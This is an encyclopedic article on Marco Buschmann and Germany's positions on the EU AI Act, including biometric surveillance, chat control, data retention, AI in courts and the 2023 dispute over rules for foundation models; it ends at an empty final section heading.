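# Marco Buschmann on the EU AI Act, AI liability and foundation model rules

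## Buschmann, his ministry and the AI Act proposal, 2021–2022

Marco Buschmann, a lawyer born on 1 August 1977, belongs to Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP), a liberal party with close ties to business. He was Federal Minister of Justice from 8 December 2021 to 7 November 2024, in Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition of his Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the FDP. Most of the negotiation of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, took place during his term. The Act is the European Union law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Justice Ministry and the economics ministry jointly led the German side of the negotiation. The Justice Ministry was also responsible for liability, copyright and criminal law, and AI was beginning to raise new questions in all three.

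Buschmann's own share in Germany's AI policy is harder to establish than his title suggests. He stated some of it himself, some came from his officials, and much was the agreed position of a three-party coalition that included his party.

### Career

Buschmann joined the FDP in 1994 as a teenager in Gelsenkirchen. He studied law in Bonn, passed his second state examination in 2007 and joined the international law firm White & Case in Düsseldorf. In 2009 he entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, where he sat on the legal affairs committee and became his group's legal affairs spokesman in 2013. That autumn the FDP missed the five per cent threshold and lost all its seats. Buschmann ran the party's organisation as federal executive director from 2014 and returned to parliament with the party in 2017 as chief whip.

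In opposition he often used the *Kleine Anfrage*, a written question that the government has to answer. According to Sehl and Zimmermann (2023), in *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, the FDP produced more than 2,800 of them under his direction. The next opposition sent his own government the same kind of questions, and much of what is public about the German position on the AI Act comes from the answers.

After the 2021 election he helped lead the FDP's delegation in the coalition talks, alongside the party leader Christian Lindner, Volker Wissing and Bettina Stark-Watzinger. When the coalition broke up, he announced his resignation on 6 November 2024, and the federal president dismissed him the next day. Wissing left the FDP, stayed in the government and took over the Justice Ministry. Buschmann became the FDP's general secretary in December 2024, according to EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders.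 In February 2025 the party won 4.3 per cent and fell out of the Bundestag again.

In February 2026 he returned to his old firm, White & Case, as counsel in Berlin. The firm's profile of him, *Dr. Marco Buschmann*, describes a practice in mergers and company law with a focus on infrastructure, energy and technology. It lists publications from 2008 to 2021 on loans, company law and property rights, the subject of his doctoral thesis, but none on AI. Since 2026 he has also sat on the advisory board of Acceederate, a regulatory technology company. Regulatory technology is software that helps businesses comply with rules.

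### Freedom and bureaucracy

Buschmann gave his general view of what the state may do in three interviews as minister. In the first, *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, published in the magazine *Focus* in November 2022, Tuma and Wernig (2022) quoted his credo to him: freedom need not justify itself, while "every intrusion into freedom and fundamental rights must be justified". Asked whether this had ever put him in a difficult position as minister, he called that normal and said that people constantly brought him well-meant proposals and he often had to explain why he did not follow them. Asked whether the rule for the pandemic was "in dubio pro freedom, not pro mask", he answered that "in dubio pro libertate" (when in doubt, for liberty) was the life principle of all liberals.

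This rule concerns the burden of proof, and it leaves room for restrictions. Buschmann told the same interviewers that there could hardly be too much freedom of opinion, though it ended where it violated other legally protected interests. He also defended a recent change to the criminal offence of incitement to hatred, which his critics thought too broad. He argued that EU law required the change and that the offence had very high thresholds.

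Buschmann's dispute with the interior minister, Nancy Faeser (SPD), over telephone and internet data clarifies what he considered sufficient justification. He thought a concrete suspicion could justify collecting data about a person, but that a general interest in security was not enough to collect data about everybody. Faeser wanted providers to store users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, as a precaution. Buschmann wanted "quick freeze", under which the authorities have data preserved only once they have a specific reason. In July 2023 he told Sehl and Zimmermann that he had been present when the coalition partners negotiated the wording on this point, and that it ruled out storing any data without cause, including IP addresses. He added that Faeser, as interior minister, tended to rank security well above freedom, which he called a fairly conventional division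 of roles.

His case against bureaucracy, by contrast, is mainly economic. In August 2023 he told Jungholt and Schuster (2023), in *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, that many companies suffered from "bureaucracy burn-out". He said European, federal and state rules took so much time that firms neglected their core business, and growth suffered. He proposed regular checks on whether each rule was still necessary. The state might suspend a rule temporarily and abolish it if no serious problems followed. Since many rules come from Europe, he wanted to raise the matter with the European Commission together with the economics minister, Robert Habeck of the Greens. He also wanted the EU to adopt Germany's index of bureaucracy costs, so that anyone could see whether the burden was rising and who was responsible.

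The two strands suggest different priorities for AI rules, since distrust of surveillance would favour firm limits on police use of facial recognition, while concern about overburdened companies would favour few duties for software developers. But the link to the AI Act is an inference, because he did not mention the law in any of the three interviews, including the one in *Focus*, which appeared only four days after Germany had sent Brussels its written comments on the Act. He also did not always speak in the same capacity. In August 2023, asked about the far-right AfD's poll ratings, he said that he did not deal with party-political questions as a minister, but that the ratings troubled him as a member of parliament.

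### Who held the lead in Berlin

Scholz settled responsibility for the AI Act on the day his government took office, in a decree that redistributed digital policy among the ministries. The federal government explained the arrangement in September 2022 in a reply to the Christian Democratic opposition (CDU/CSU) (Bundesregierung, 2022). Habeck's economics ministry and Buschmann's justice ministry shared the lead in the EU's negotiating bodies until the talks ended. The digital ministry under Wissing, also of the FDP, took part in the coordination between ministries and then presented the agreed position in the Telecommunications Council, where EU ministers dealt with the draft.

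Wissing, the most visible German minister in Brussels, therefore did not have the lead. He could argue for his own view at home, but in the Council he had to speak for the whole government. The arrangement confused even people who had read the government's reply. The opposition motion *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, July 2023) cites the reply for the claim that Wissing's ministry was supposed to conduct the actual negotiations in Brussels, which goes further than what the government had written. On the next page, the motion counts his ministry among three with the lead.

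In the motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion mainly complained that the split reflected disagreement about AI among all three governing parties and their ministries. It argued that this disagreement had weakened Germany's influence in Brussels and kept Wissing from pressing for innovation. An opposition party has good reason to describe a government as divided, and the motion offers little evidence of who wanted what. The government's own record does support the narrower claim that agreement was slow. In September 2022, well over a year after the Commission had published its draft, the Bundesregierung answered fourteen of the opposition's questions with a single reply, that the ministries were still working out their position. Those questions concerned the definition of AI, the high-risk category and biometrics, among other things.

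A German position on the AI Act needed the consent of Habeck's ministry at the least, and usually that of others, including an interior ministry whose priorities Buschmann openly disputed. Such a position does not establish Buschmann's personal view, though it is still relevant to it because his officials helped to write it. Statements from his ministry alone are better evidence of his view, but weaker than his own words. For example, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that Christian Meyer-Seitz, a department head at the ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee in March 2022 that Germany would not use AI for remote biometric identification. Meyer-Seitz was speaking as an official describing government policy.

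### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, eight months before Buschmann took office. Much like EU law on machines or toys, the draft treats AI as a product that has to be safe before anyone sells it. A provider's obligations depend on what the product is for.

| Risk level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring: rating people by their behaviour | Ban |
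| High | Software that selects job applicants | Binding requirements and a conformity assessment before sale |
| Limited | A chatbot | Duty to tell users that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

Most of the law concerns the second row. Heuking's *The new EU regulation on artificial intelligence*, a law firm's overview of the draft, lists critical infrastructure, education, employee management, law enforcement, migration and the courts among the high-risk areas. A provider in one of these areas has to show, in a conformity assessment, that its system meets the law's requirements. Harmonised standards make this easier. The European standards bodies write these technical norms at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

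This scheme works well for a system built for one purpose but not for a general-purpose model, whose developer leaves the purpose to the customer. The same language model can write birthday verses or rank job applicants. Only ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, and the developer may never learn that the model is used for it. The company that builds the recruitment tool knows the use, but may know too little about the data that went into the model to produce the documentation the law requires. The CDU/CSU raised this problem in its questions of 2022, when it asked about providers who would face duties without having the data needed to fulfil them.

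In August 2023, the Bundesregierung (2023) rejected the crude solution of putting every such model in the high-risk class. It argued that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) has uses in many areas, while the AI Act regulates high-risk AI only in certain ones. It was still examining what to require instead.

### The Council position of December 2022

An EU regulation of this kind needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Each first works out its own version of the Commission's draft. The Council's version is called a general approach. It has no legal force, but it commits the Council's negotiators to a starting position for the trilogue, the closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final text.

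Germany came late to this work. Because of the 2021 election, the previous government had submitted no opinion on the draft and left the task to its successor. The new government followed the coalition agreement, which it quoted to the opposition as authoritative. In the agreement, the three parties supported the AI Act and its risk-based approach and promised to protect digital civil rights, define liability rules and avoid prior regulation that hampers innovation. They also wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring by the state. Supporting the Act was in some tension with the promise on prior regulation, because the core of the Act is a conformity assessment before sale, which is itself prior regulation. How far the two conflicted depended on the word "hampers", which a liberal and a Green minister could read differently. Buschmann had helped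 negotiate the agreement, but there is no known account of his part in the passage on AI.

The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency drafts the compromises. France presented one in June 2022, and the Czech Republic presented another on 15 July and asked for written comments. Germany sent detailed comments in October and on 8 November. On 18 November Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, agreed on the text with Germany's support, though Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that Berlin still hoped for changes. The ministers adopted the text unanimously on 6 December.

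Germany voted yes and put a reservation on record. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022), the government supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects". It referred to its comments of 8 November and trusted that the coming negotiations would take them seriously. The CDU/CSU later called this a merely limited agreement, but the wording is milder than that because it attaches no condition to the vote. In August 2023 the government named the general approach and the improvements sought in the statement as the joint basis of its line in the trilogue.

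Germany's substantive positions were in its comments, which the government did not publish. EURACTIV, a Brussels news outlet, obtained several of the documents. Its newsletter *Tech Brief* (2023) placed Germany much closer to Parliament than to the Council majority on biometric and emotion recognition, predictive policing, AI at the workplace and the classification of high-risk systems. Germany also complained of inconsistencies with existing rules on data protection, financial services, insurance and medical devices. It asked for more freedom to use military algorithms for civilian purposes, for instance when the armed forces help after a natural disaster.

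The Germans wanted the requirements for general-purpose AI to be predictable, relevant and proportionate. They argued that responsibilities along the supply chain were hard to trace and that providers might face problems leading to "investment and innovation attentisms", from a German term for firms holding back and waiting. By then the Council had largely postponed the question. According to the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, the ministers agreed to keep generative AI mostly out of the law for the time being and to have the Commission first assess the consequences and consult. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before they met, and within months the question had become the most contested one in the negotiation.

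The civil rights organisation Digitalcourage made a German government position paper public online in January 2023. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023), an article in the newspaper *nd*, cites several of the paper's demands for stricter rules, including an EU-wide end to the automated scoring of debtors and of people claiming social housing. The German government had also lobbied to move the authorities' own use of AI from the regulation into a separate law.

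Buschmann is not known to have commented on the December position. Its demands for tighter limits on scoring and surveillance fit what he said elsewhere about liberty, and its call for proportionate duties fits what he said about bureaucracy, but both fit the coalition agreement equally well. Digitalcourage accused the whole government of breaking that agreement because the paper would let investigators run facial recognition on recorded images.

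## Limits on state use of AI: facial recognition, message scanning and courts, 2022–2024

Digitalcourage's accusation rested on the difference between live and retrospective facial recognition. In live use, software compares people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces while they are still there. In retrospective use, investigators make the comparison later, using recordings or photographs. The coalition agreement did not distinguish between the two. Besides its demand about public spaces, it rejected all biometric capture for surveillance, as 17 organisations reminded members of parliament in AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024). The German negotiators in Brussels worked with a narrower promise, and the gap between the two promises became important in 2024.

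### Remote biometric identification in the AI Act

The Justice Ministry's early position was mixed. In March 2022, its department head Christian Meyer-Seitz ruled out remote identification for Germany but also asked for a separate chapter of the AI Act on the security authorities, according to Simon Lüthje's *AI Act: Federal government speaks out against AI-based surveillance*, an article on a technology blog. He argued that the police should have more room to protect public safety "than if someone monitors his private property with AI". He also wanted people to have much stronger rights to find out how AI systems had affected them.

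The final Act treats live and retrospective use of facial recognition very differently. Article 5, which lists the forbidden practices, separately bans one way of building face databases.

| Practice | Rule | Exceptions and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public spaces | Forbidden, with exceptions | Search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; a threat to life or of a terrorist attack; suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve first. In an emergency the police have 24 hours to apply. |
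| Retrospective identification | Allowed as high-risk AI | Police must apply to a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. The first identification of a suspect needs no approval. |
| Using AI to build face databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or surveillance footage | Forbidden | None |

The exemption in the second row is wide, because investigators most often want the technology to put a name to an unknown face. In every retrospective search, though, the police must have a link to a crime and may not make a decision that legally harms someone based on a match alone.

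Germany therefore did not get the complete exclusion that the coalition agreement had called for. But the exceptions for live use apply in a member state only once it passes a law permitting them, and every state may set stricter rules for both kinds of use. On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, the signatories of the open letter asked the Bundestag to do so.

heise online's *Data protection amendment*, a report on a Bundestag hearing later that year, describes the three coalition parties as agreed that they would not use the remaining loopholes for biometric surveillance. Eike Richter, a constitutional lawyer at the Hamburg police academy, told the members that he had no constitutional objection to an explicit ban. He thought the police already lacked permission, since no law granted it, but that this safeguard was apparently not working. Matthias Marx of the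 Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, gave the example of PerIS, a surveillance system that police in Saxony had commissioned and forces in other states were also using. He said the public had learned of it mainly through a parliamentary question. The coalition broke up without having passed a ban.

### The draft on police powers of August 2024

In August 2024 a draft from Nancy Faeser's interior ministry became public. It would have given the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) new powers to search homes covertly where there were signs of a planned terrorist attack, match biometric data against images on the internet, and analyse data it already held, including with AI tools. Buschmann attacked the draft in the newspaper *Bild*. He said "There will be no powers for secret snooping in homes" and called such searches "a complete taboo", according to the English version in Aussiedlerbote's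 *Minister of Justice Buschmann rejects Faeser's BKA plans*.

Buschmann's specific objections in these remarks concerned only the searches. He added that as "Minister of the Constitution" he rejected "such ideas" and that the proposal would pass neither the cabinet nor parliament. "Such ideas" most naturally refers to the searches, but Aussiedlerbote places the sentence after its description of the biometric powers and presents it as a comment on the whole draft. A reader could easily conclude that he had rejected facial matching too. The quotations do not support that reading, and what followed also counts against it.

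### The coalition's security package

On 23 August 2024, a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen. The coalition responded with a security package that included biometric matching. The SPD, Green and FDP parliamentary groups jointly introduced the bill on terrorism, so it did not formally come from the government or Buschmann's ministry.

Stephan Schindler, a lawyer at the University of Kassel, analysed the bill for the Bundestag. *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (Schindler, 2024) explains that the bill would have let the BKA, the Federal Police and prosecutors compare faces and voices with publicly accessible material on the internet. The prosecutors' power was to be set out in a new section 98d of the code of criminal procedure. The Justice Ministry is responsible for criminal procedure, so a coalition government would be very unlikely to change the code without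 the justice minister's consent.

Buschmann's own arguments for the matching powers are harder to trace than the coalition's. The bill's sponsors wanted to identify and locate suspected terrorists and other suspects. They could cite the recent, embarrassing case of Daniela Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, who had been in hiding for decades when a journalist found pictures of her online with a face search engine. Schindler accepted that the case showed a practical need. The bill was also compatible with the narrow form of the coalition's promise, because it covered only retrospective matching and put no live cameras in public places.

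The plan was much harder to reconcile with the agreement's rejection of biometric capture for surveillance, and Schindler concluded that the provisions did not meet constitutional requirements as they stood. A search of this kind covers large numbers of people without their knowledge, though they have given no cause for it. Poor images produce many false matches, and the software's accuracy can vary with skin colour, age or sex. He thought the intrusion was somewhat less serious because the images are public, but some are online against the will of the people in them. He did not think the plan violated human dignity or allowed the state to compile a complete picture of anyone's personality.

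He also found gaps in the drafting. The sponsors had not settled whether the police could search with an artificially aged photograph, a computer-generated likeness based on a witness's description, or part of a face. The section on criminal procedure mentioned only image and video files, although the explanatory notes included sound recordings.

The most awkward comparison for Buschmann is with his own rule for telephone data, which requires a concrete suspicion before anyone stores data about a person. The bill required a reason for each search, but a search engine can only find faces that somebody has already collected and processed, which means the faces of everyone with a picture online. One possible answer is that the people pictured, or others, have already published the images, whereas providers would store telephone data on the state's orders. That answer is weaker for faces than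 for text, because only processing turns a photograph from a demonstration into a means of identification.

The Bundestag passed the bill in October 2024, but it failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The coalition collapsed before it could try again.

### The bills of 2026

The next government, of CDU/CSU and SPD, took up both kinds of facial recognition. It included live use in a reform of the law on the Federal Police, which guards railway stations, airports and borders. In July 2026 the coalition's majority voted to allow automatic real-time recognition in particularly dangerous situations at stations and other places under the force's control, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). There was a problem with that vote, and Hausding (2026), in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, announced a new roll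 call for 25 September, without debate. *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, from the news agency dpa, reported that this time the bill won an absolute majority of all members and that the Bundesrat also agreed. Germany has thus decided to use an exception that the three-party coalition had promised not to use.

Retrospective matching returned in a separate set of bills for the BKA, the Federal Police, the migration office and criminal procedure. The Justice Ministry, by then under an SPD minister, published the draft on criminal procedure in March 2026. Pia Sombetzki and Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch accused both ministries of repeating the faults of the 2024 package. Their *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* (2026) called for the drafts to be withdrawn and for a general ban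 on biometric mass recognition.

Much of the legal dispute concerns the third row of the table above. The Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), in which parliament's research services studied earlier versions of the drafts, first examined whether the police could search the internet for a face without a database. In practice they cannot, because although software can compare two given pictures directly, finding one face among billions requires images that have already been gathered, converted into numerical templates and indexed. If a program began crawling the web only when an officer submitted a photograph, it would need months or years, and the web would have changed before it finished.

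The AI Act may not forbid the plan. The Bundestag's researchers pointed out that the ban applies only if two further conditions are met. First, the collection has to be untargeted, so a new database built for one investigation and limited to a defined group might be lawful, though hardly practical. Second, an AI system has to build the database. An ordinary crawler that downloads pictures by fixed rules is not AI in the Act's sense, and older methods can extract facial features without machine learning. The researchers thought the drafts too vague for a final judgment, but they concluded that the Act's national security exemption would not apply. It would cover a tool used only against terrorism, while the drafts also applied to ordinary crime, witnesses and asylum seekers.

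Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann dispute the second condition. They argue that the ban applies because only AI can turn the collected images into searchable biometric patterns. They are probably right about any system good enough to be useful, because modern face recognition depends on trained neural networks. The drafts would also let the authorities avoid the problem by sending their images to private companies, including companies outside the EU. One candidate, Clearview AI, has received fines from several European data protection authorities, including one of €30.5 million in the Netherlands.

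The matter came up again on 21 September 2026, when the Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reported that the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, welcomed the chance to use providers such as PimEyes because the AI Act forbids the authorities to collect the images themselves. Köver objected that the Act also forbids the providers to collect them. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, said that the safeguards were insufficient and that the government could not rely, as it had tried to, on the constitutional court's rulings on video surveillance and number plates. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills, saying that officers could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason. Almost everyone except the police representatives wanted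 changes. More than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the bills by their first reading in July, according to Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*.

### Chat control

The second case concerns private messages. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, under which a court or an independent authority could order a messaging service to search its users' communications. Critics call the proposal "chat control". To find known images, the service would compare each file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of those images. The list would not cover new images or attempts by adults to groom children, so the service would need AI to recognise them.

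End-to-end encryption complicates this, because only the sender and recipient can read the message. A provider under such an order would have to scan messages on the user's device before they are encrypted, which is known as client-side scanning. Opponents object that the software would inspect the messages of people who are not suspected of anything, and that a scanner on every phone creates a weakness that others could exploit. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a thousand would also produce a million false reports for every billion harmless pictures scanned.

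The case for scanning messages is nonetheless serious. Child abuse images circulate in private channels where the children cannot report them, and tips from providers start many investigations. If scanning remains voluntary, each company decides whether to do it, and a company that encrypts everything cannot see the images.

Buschmann's opposition to mandatory scanning followed from his usual demand for a concrete suspicion. The three coalition parties had also rejected the scanning of private communication in their coalition agreement. Germany was among the states whose resistance in the Council kept the proposal from reaching a majority during his term. In November 2023, the European Parliament decided that it wanted scanning only where there was a suspicion, and none in end-to-end encrypted services. Two years later, a year after Buschmann left office, the member states agreed on a position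 that dropped the obligation and let providers continue to scan voluntarily, which allowed negotiations with the Parliament to begin.

### Quick freeze

Unlike scanning, data retention concerns the records of a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where, and not its content. Buschmann's alternative, quick freeze, was published as a draft on 24 October 2024. The FDP's *Quick-Freeze statt Massenüberwachung* (2024), a party article that presents the plan favourably, describes two steps. First, investigators who suspect a serious crime ask a judge to order a provider to preserve the relevant records. In urgent cases a prosecutor can give the order, but a court has to confirm it soon afterwards. The investigators then have a month to firm up the suspicion, which can be extended in certain circumstances by up to three months. They need a second order to look at the data.

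The draft would have extended the state's powers in one respect. Existing law let investigators obtain such records only for particularly serious crimes and only about a suspect, whereas the draft would have allowed a freeze before they had any suspect. Buschmann objected to collecting everyone's data in advance. "Such an instrument of mass surveillance does not fit our liberal constitutional state," he said of blanket retention. He also argued that every attempt to introduce it in Germany had failed in the courts.

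The plan's weakness is that providers cannot freeze data they have already deleted, and most delete it within days. If the police learn of a crime a month later, the IP address that might have led to the offender is gone. This was Faeser's main reason for wanting general storage of IP addresses. Buschmann gave the states and professional associations six weeks to comment on his draft, but he left office two weeks into that period. The CDU/CSU and SPD sided with Faeser in their 2025 coalition agreement, which provides for storing IP addresses for three months.

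### Judges and machines

Buschmann opposed letting AI decide court cases. On 29 March 2023, he addressed a congress of judges and prosecutors in Weimar on the theme "Programmed law – absolute justice?". According to the manuscript, Buschmann (2023), *Rede des Bundesministers der Justiz*, he said that only judges "of flesh and blood" may decide cases in a humane state under the rule of law. His practical reason was that only they can take account of every side of an individual case. He also gave a constitutional reason: human dignity makes the human being the measure of all things in such a state, so the right to one's lawful judge always includes a decision by a human. He said Germany had therefore sought a ban on "robo judges" in the AI Act.

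The final Act classes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk rather than banning it. Such systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Germany's concern still appears in the Act's preamble, where the legislators wrote that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but does not create a prohibition by itself. The lack of a ban may matter little in Germany, because the constitution already entrusts judicial power to the judges. An explicit ban would have had more effect in member states with weaker guarantees.

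Buschmann praised AI tools for courts, including machine translation, speech recognition and an assistant that helped the higher regional court in Stuttgart process thousands of similar claims over diesel emissions. He also liked the idea of software that finds duplicates and stock passages in long submissions and highlights what is new. This last tool comes closest to the line he wanted to draw, because a judge who reads only the highlighted parts still decides the case, but the software has influenced what the judge considers. Machine translation raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

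His successors kept to the same division of labour. In June 2025, seven months after he had left office, the federal and state justice ministers adopted a *Gemeinsame Erklärung zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2025). The declaration repeats the preamble's sentence about the final decision almost word for word and adds that the powers of prosecutors and senior court officers also deserve protection. The ministers want AI to take over recurring tasks and make files easier to handle, and they are building a shared platform for the federal and state courts to exchange their systems.

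## Foundation models and Germany's vote on the AI Act, 2023–2026

Buschmann spoke readily about judges and surveillance, but no statement of his from 2023 on foundation models has been found. These are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A dispute over them nearly brought down the AI Act in autumn 2023, while his ministry shared the lead on the German side. The evidence for Germany's position comes from government papers, officials and other ministers, especially Wissing.

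### From Parliament's draft to a deadlock

The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023. Its new Article 28b filled a gap in the Commission's draft on general-purpose models by putting duties on the developer of every foundation model, whatever its size. Before release, the developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, examine the training data for bias, test the model and write documentation for companies building on it. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was machine-made and list copyrighted training material.

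The German government avoided taking a clear position on the article. The economics ministry wrote on the government's behalf that regulation should start primarily with the application, because the risks materialise only there (*Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, a reply to the AfD, 25 October 2023). The government did, however, flatly reject a duty to give independent researchers interfaces for studying the models.

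By then Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, had proposed a compromise with different levels of duties. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to let testers attack the models before release (red-teaming) and accept outside audits afterwards. According to JD Supra's *Monthly notes on digital technology and law*, this looked workable until October.

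It failed on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Germany, France and Italy in particular opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

### Mandatory self-regulation

On 18 November 2023 the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated an informal position paper setting out their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported the Act as a whole but wanted it to regulate uses of AI, arguing that the inherent risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the ...". They therefore accepted rules for general-purpose systems that customers can put to specific uses, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models underlying those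 systems.

For those models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" with one compulsory element: every developer would have to publish a model card describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card would include details such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. Developers would also follow codes of conduct, which could build on principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process.

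An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would report breaches of the code to this body, which would publish suspected violations. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could introduce sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long the observation period should last. Introducing sanctions would have required new legislation unless the Act already provided for them.

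The three governments also opposed Spain's tiers. According to The Decoder, they were worried about an earlier idea that the code should bind only the major providers, most of them American, because customers might then trust the smaller European providers less. This worry is plausible, but it supports giving all providers the same duties and doesn't settle whether those duties should be legally binding.

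In response, an official in Parliament anonymously told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Table.Media reported on 21 November that the three countries' resistance also made a Council majority for statutory rules unlikely. Another technical meeting six days later brought no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

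No minister's name appears on the paper. Germany could hardly have joined it if the Justice Ministry had objected, but it is not known whether Buschmann pressed for it or merely agreed. Wissing's role is clearer. He told the Bundestag's digital committee in December that he had personally proposed the G7 code of conduct for AI developers, partly to prepare for the AI Act talks, and that such a code was the right approach.

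### Innovation against responsibility

German industry associations backed the three governments. Bitkom, the digital industry association, argued that a model's size does not measure its risk and that developers cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything their customers build. It warned that strict rules would drive AI companies and experts out of Europe. The German AI Association (2023), with more than 400 member companies, objected to sorting models by the computing power used to train them. It feared that compliance costs and the risk of having to reveal trade secrets would put European developers behind foreign competitors.

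The association's support was conditional on developers meeting a clear list of minimum requirements, because many of its members use other companies' models. Without enough documentation, a small company using a model for a high-risk purpose would face a liability risk it could not manage. The association also supported the spirit of a compromise proposal under which model providers would have obligations to the companies that integrate their models. On this point, its position was closer to Parliament's than its praise for the three governments suggests.

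Critics of self-regulation focus on the same problem. A company that sells recruitment software can test its product and block some bad answers, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. Any bias from the training data therefore remains, and every other company using the model has to find and contain it separately. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis argued that the three governments would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of users, public agencies and small firms.

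This is a serious objection to the governments' premise. The fault may already be in the model, and only its developer may be able to repair it, even though some harms arise only in use, such as when an employer relies on a biased model and someone loses a job. The governments partly conceded this when they asked for red-teaming and wanted codes to protect foundation models against abuse.

The other objection concerned enforcement. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said at a Science Media Center press briefing (2023) that a company can leave a voluntary code when it loses interest, as Elon Musk's Twitter had done. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. The governments had envisaged a supervisory body and possible penalties later, so Bareis went too far when he wrote that there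 would be no external check or sanctions. But the governments had committed to neither, and a developer could have ignored the code for some time without penalty. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also opposed their government's plan. They warned that leaving foundation models out of the law would create legal uncertainty for citizens and companies, Table.Media reported.

### The compromise of December 2023

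The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. It imposed duties on the developers of all foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Developers must keep technical documentation, give companies building on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of freely available open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

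The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The developer of any model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

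| Question | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Model card for every model | Legal duty, with exceptions for open source |
| Stricter tier | Rejected | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Codes | Main instrument | A way to show compliance with legal duties |
| Penalties | None at first, possible later | Fines, from August 2026 |

There was immediate disagreement about how much of the German position had survived. On 13 December, the Bundestag's digital committee questioned Franziska Brantner of the Greens, a parliamentary state secretary in Habeck's ministry. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), she said that Germany had never wanted to exclude foundation models from the regulation entirely. She said it had wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones, and that the negotiators had chosen exactly this approach for models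 without systemic risk. She called the result on foundation models very close to Germany's proposal.

That reading was generous. The governments had explicitly rejected two tiers three weeks earlier. Germany kept the codes it preferred, but they now accompanied the binding duties it had wanted them to replace. Hacker thought that the three countries' "fundamental opposition" had failed. Brantner's claim holds best for ordinary models, where the main duties are about transparency and a code can spell them out.

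Parsa Marvi of the SPD, a member of the coalition, criticised the threshold in the committee. He pointed out that developers were moving towards smaller models, so computing power might become a poor guide to danger. Brantner replied that the EU could also use other criteria and adapt the classification over time. In the Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich, warned that unclear rules might protect large companies that can afford compliance from smaller competitors that cannot.

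Industry was divided over the agreement. Bitkom (2023) called it a political "shop-window success" at the expense of business and society and said the rules for generative AI went too far. The German AI Association, which represents smaller companies, welcomed the agreement in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a decisive step towards legal certainty.

### Germany's late yes

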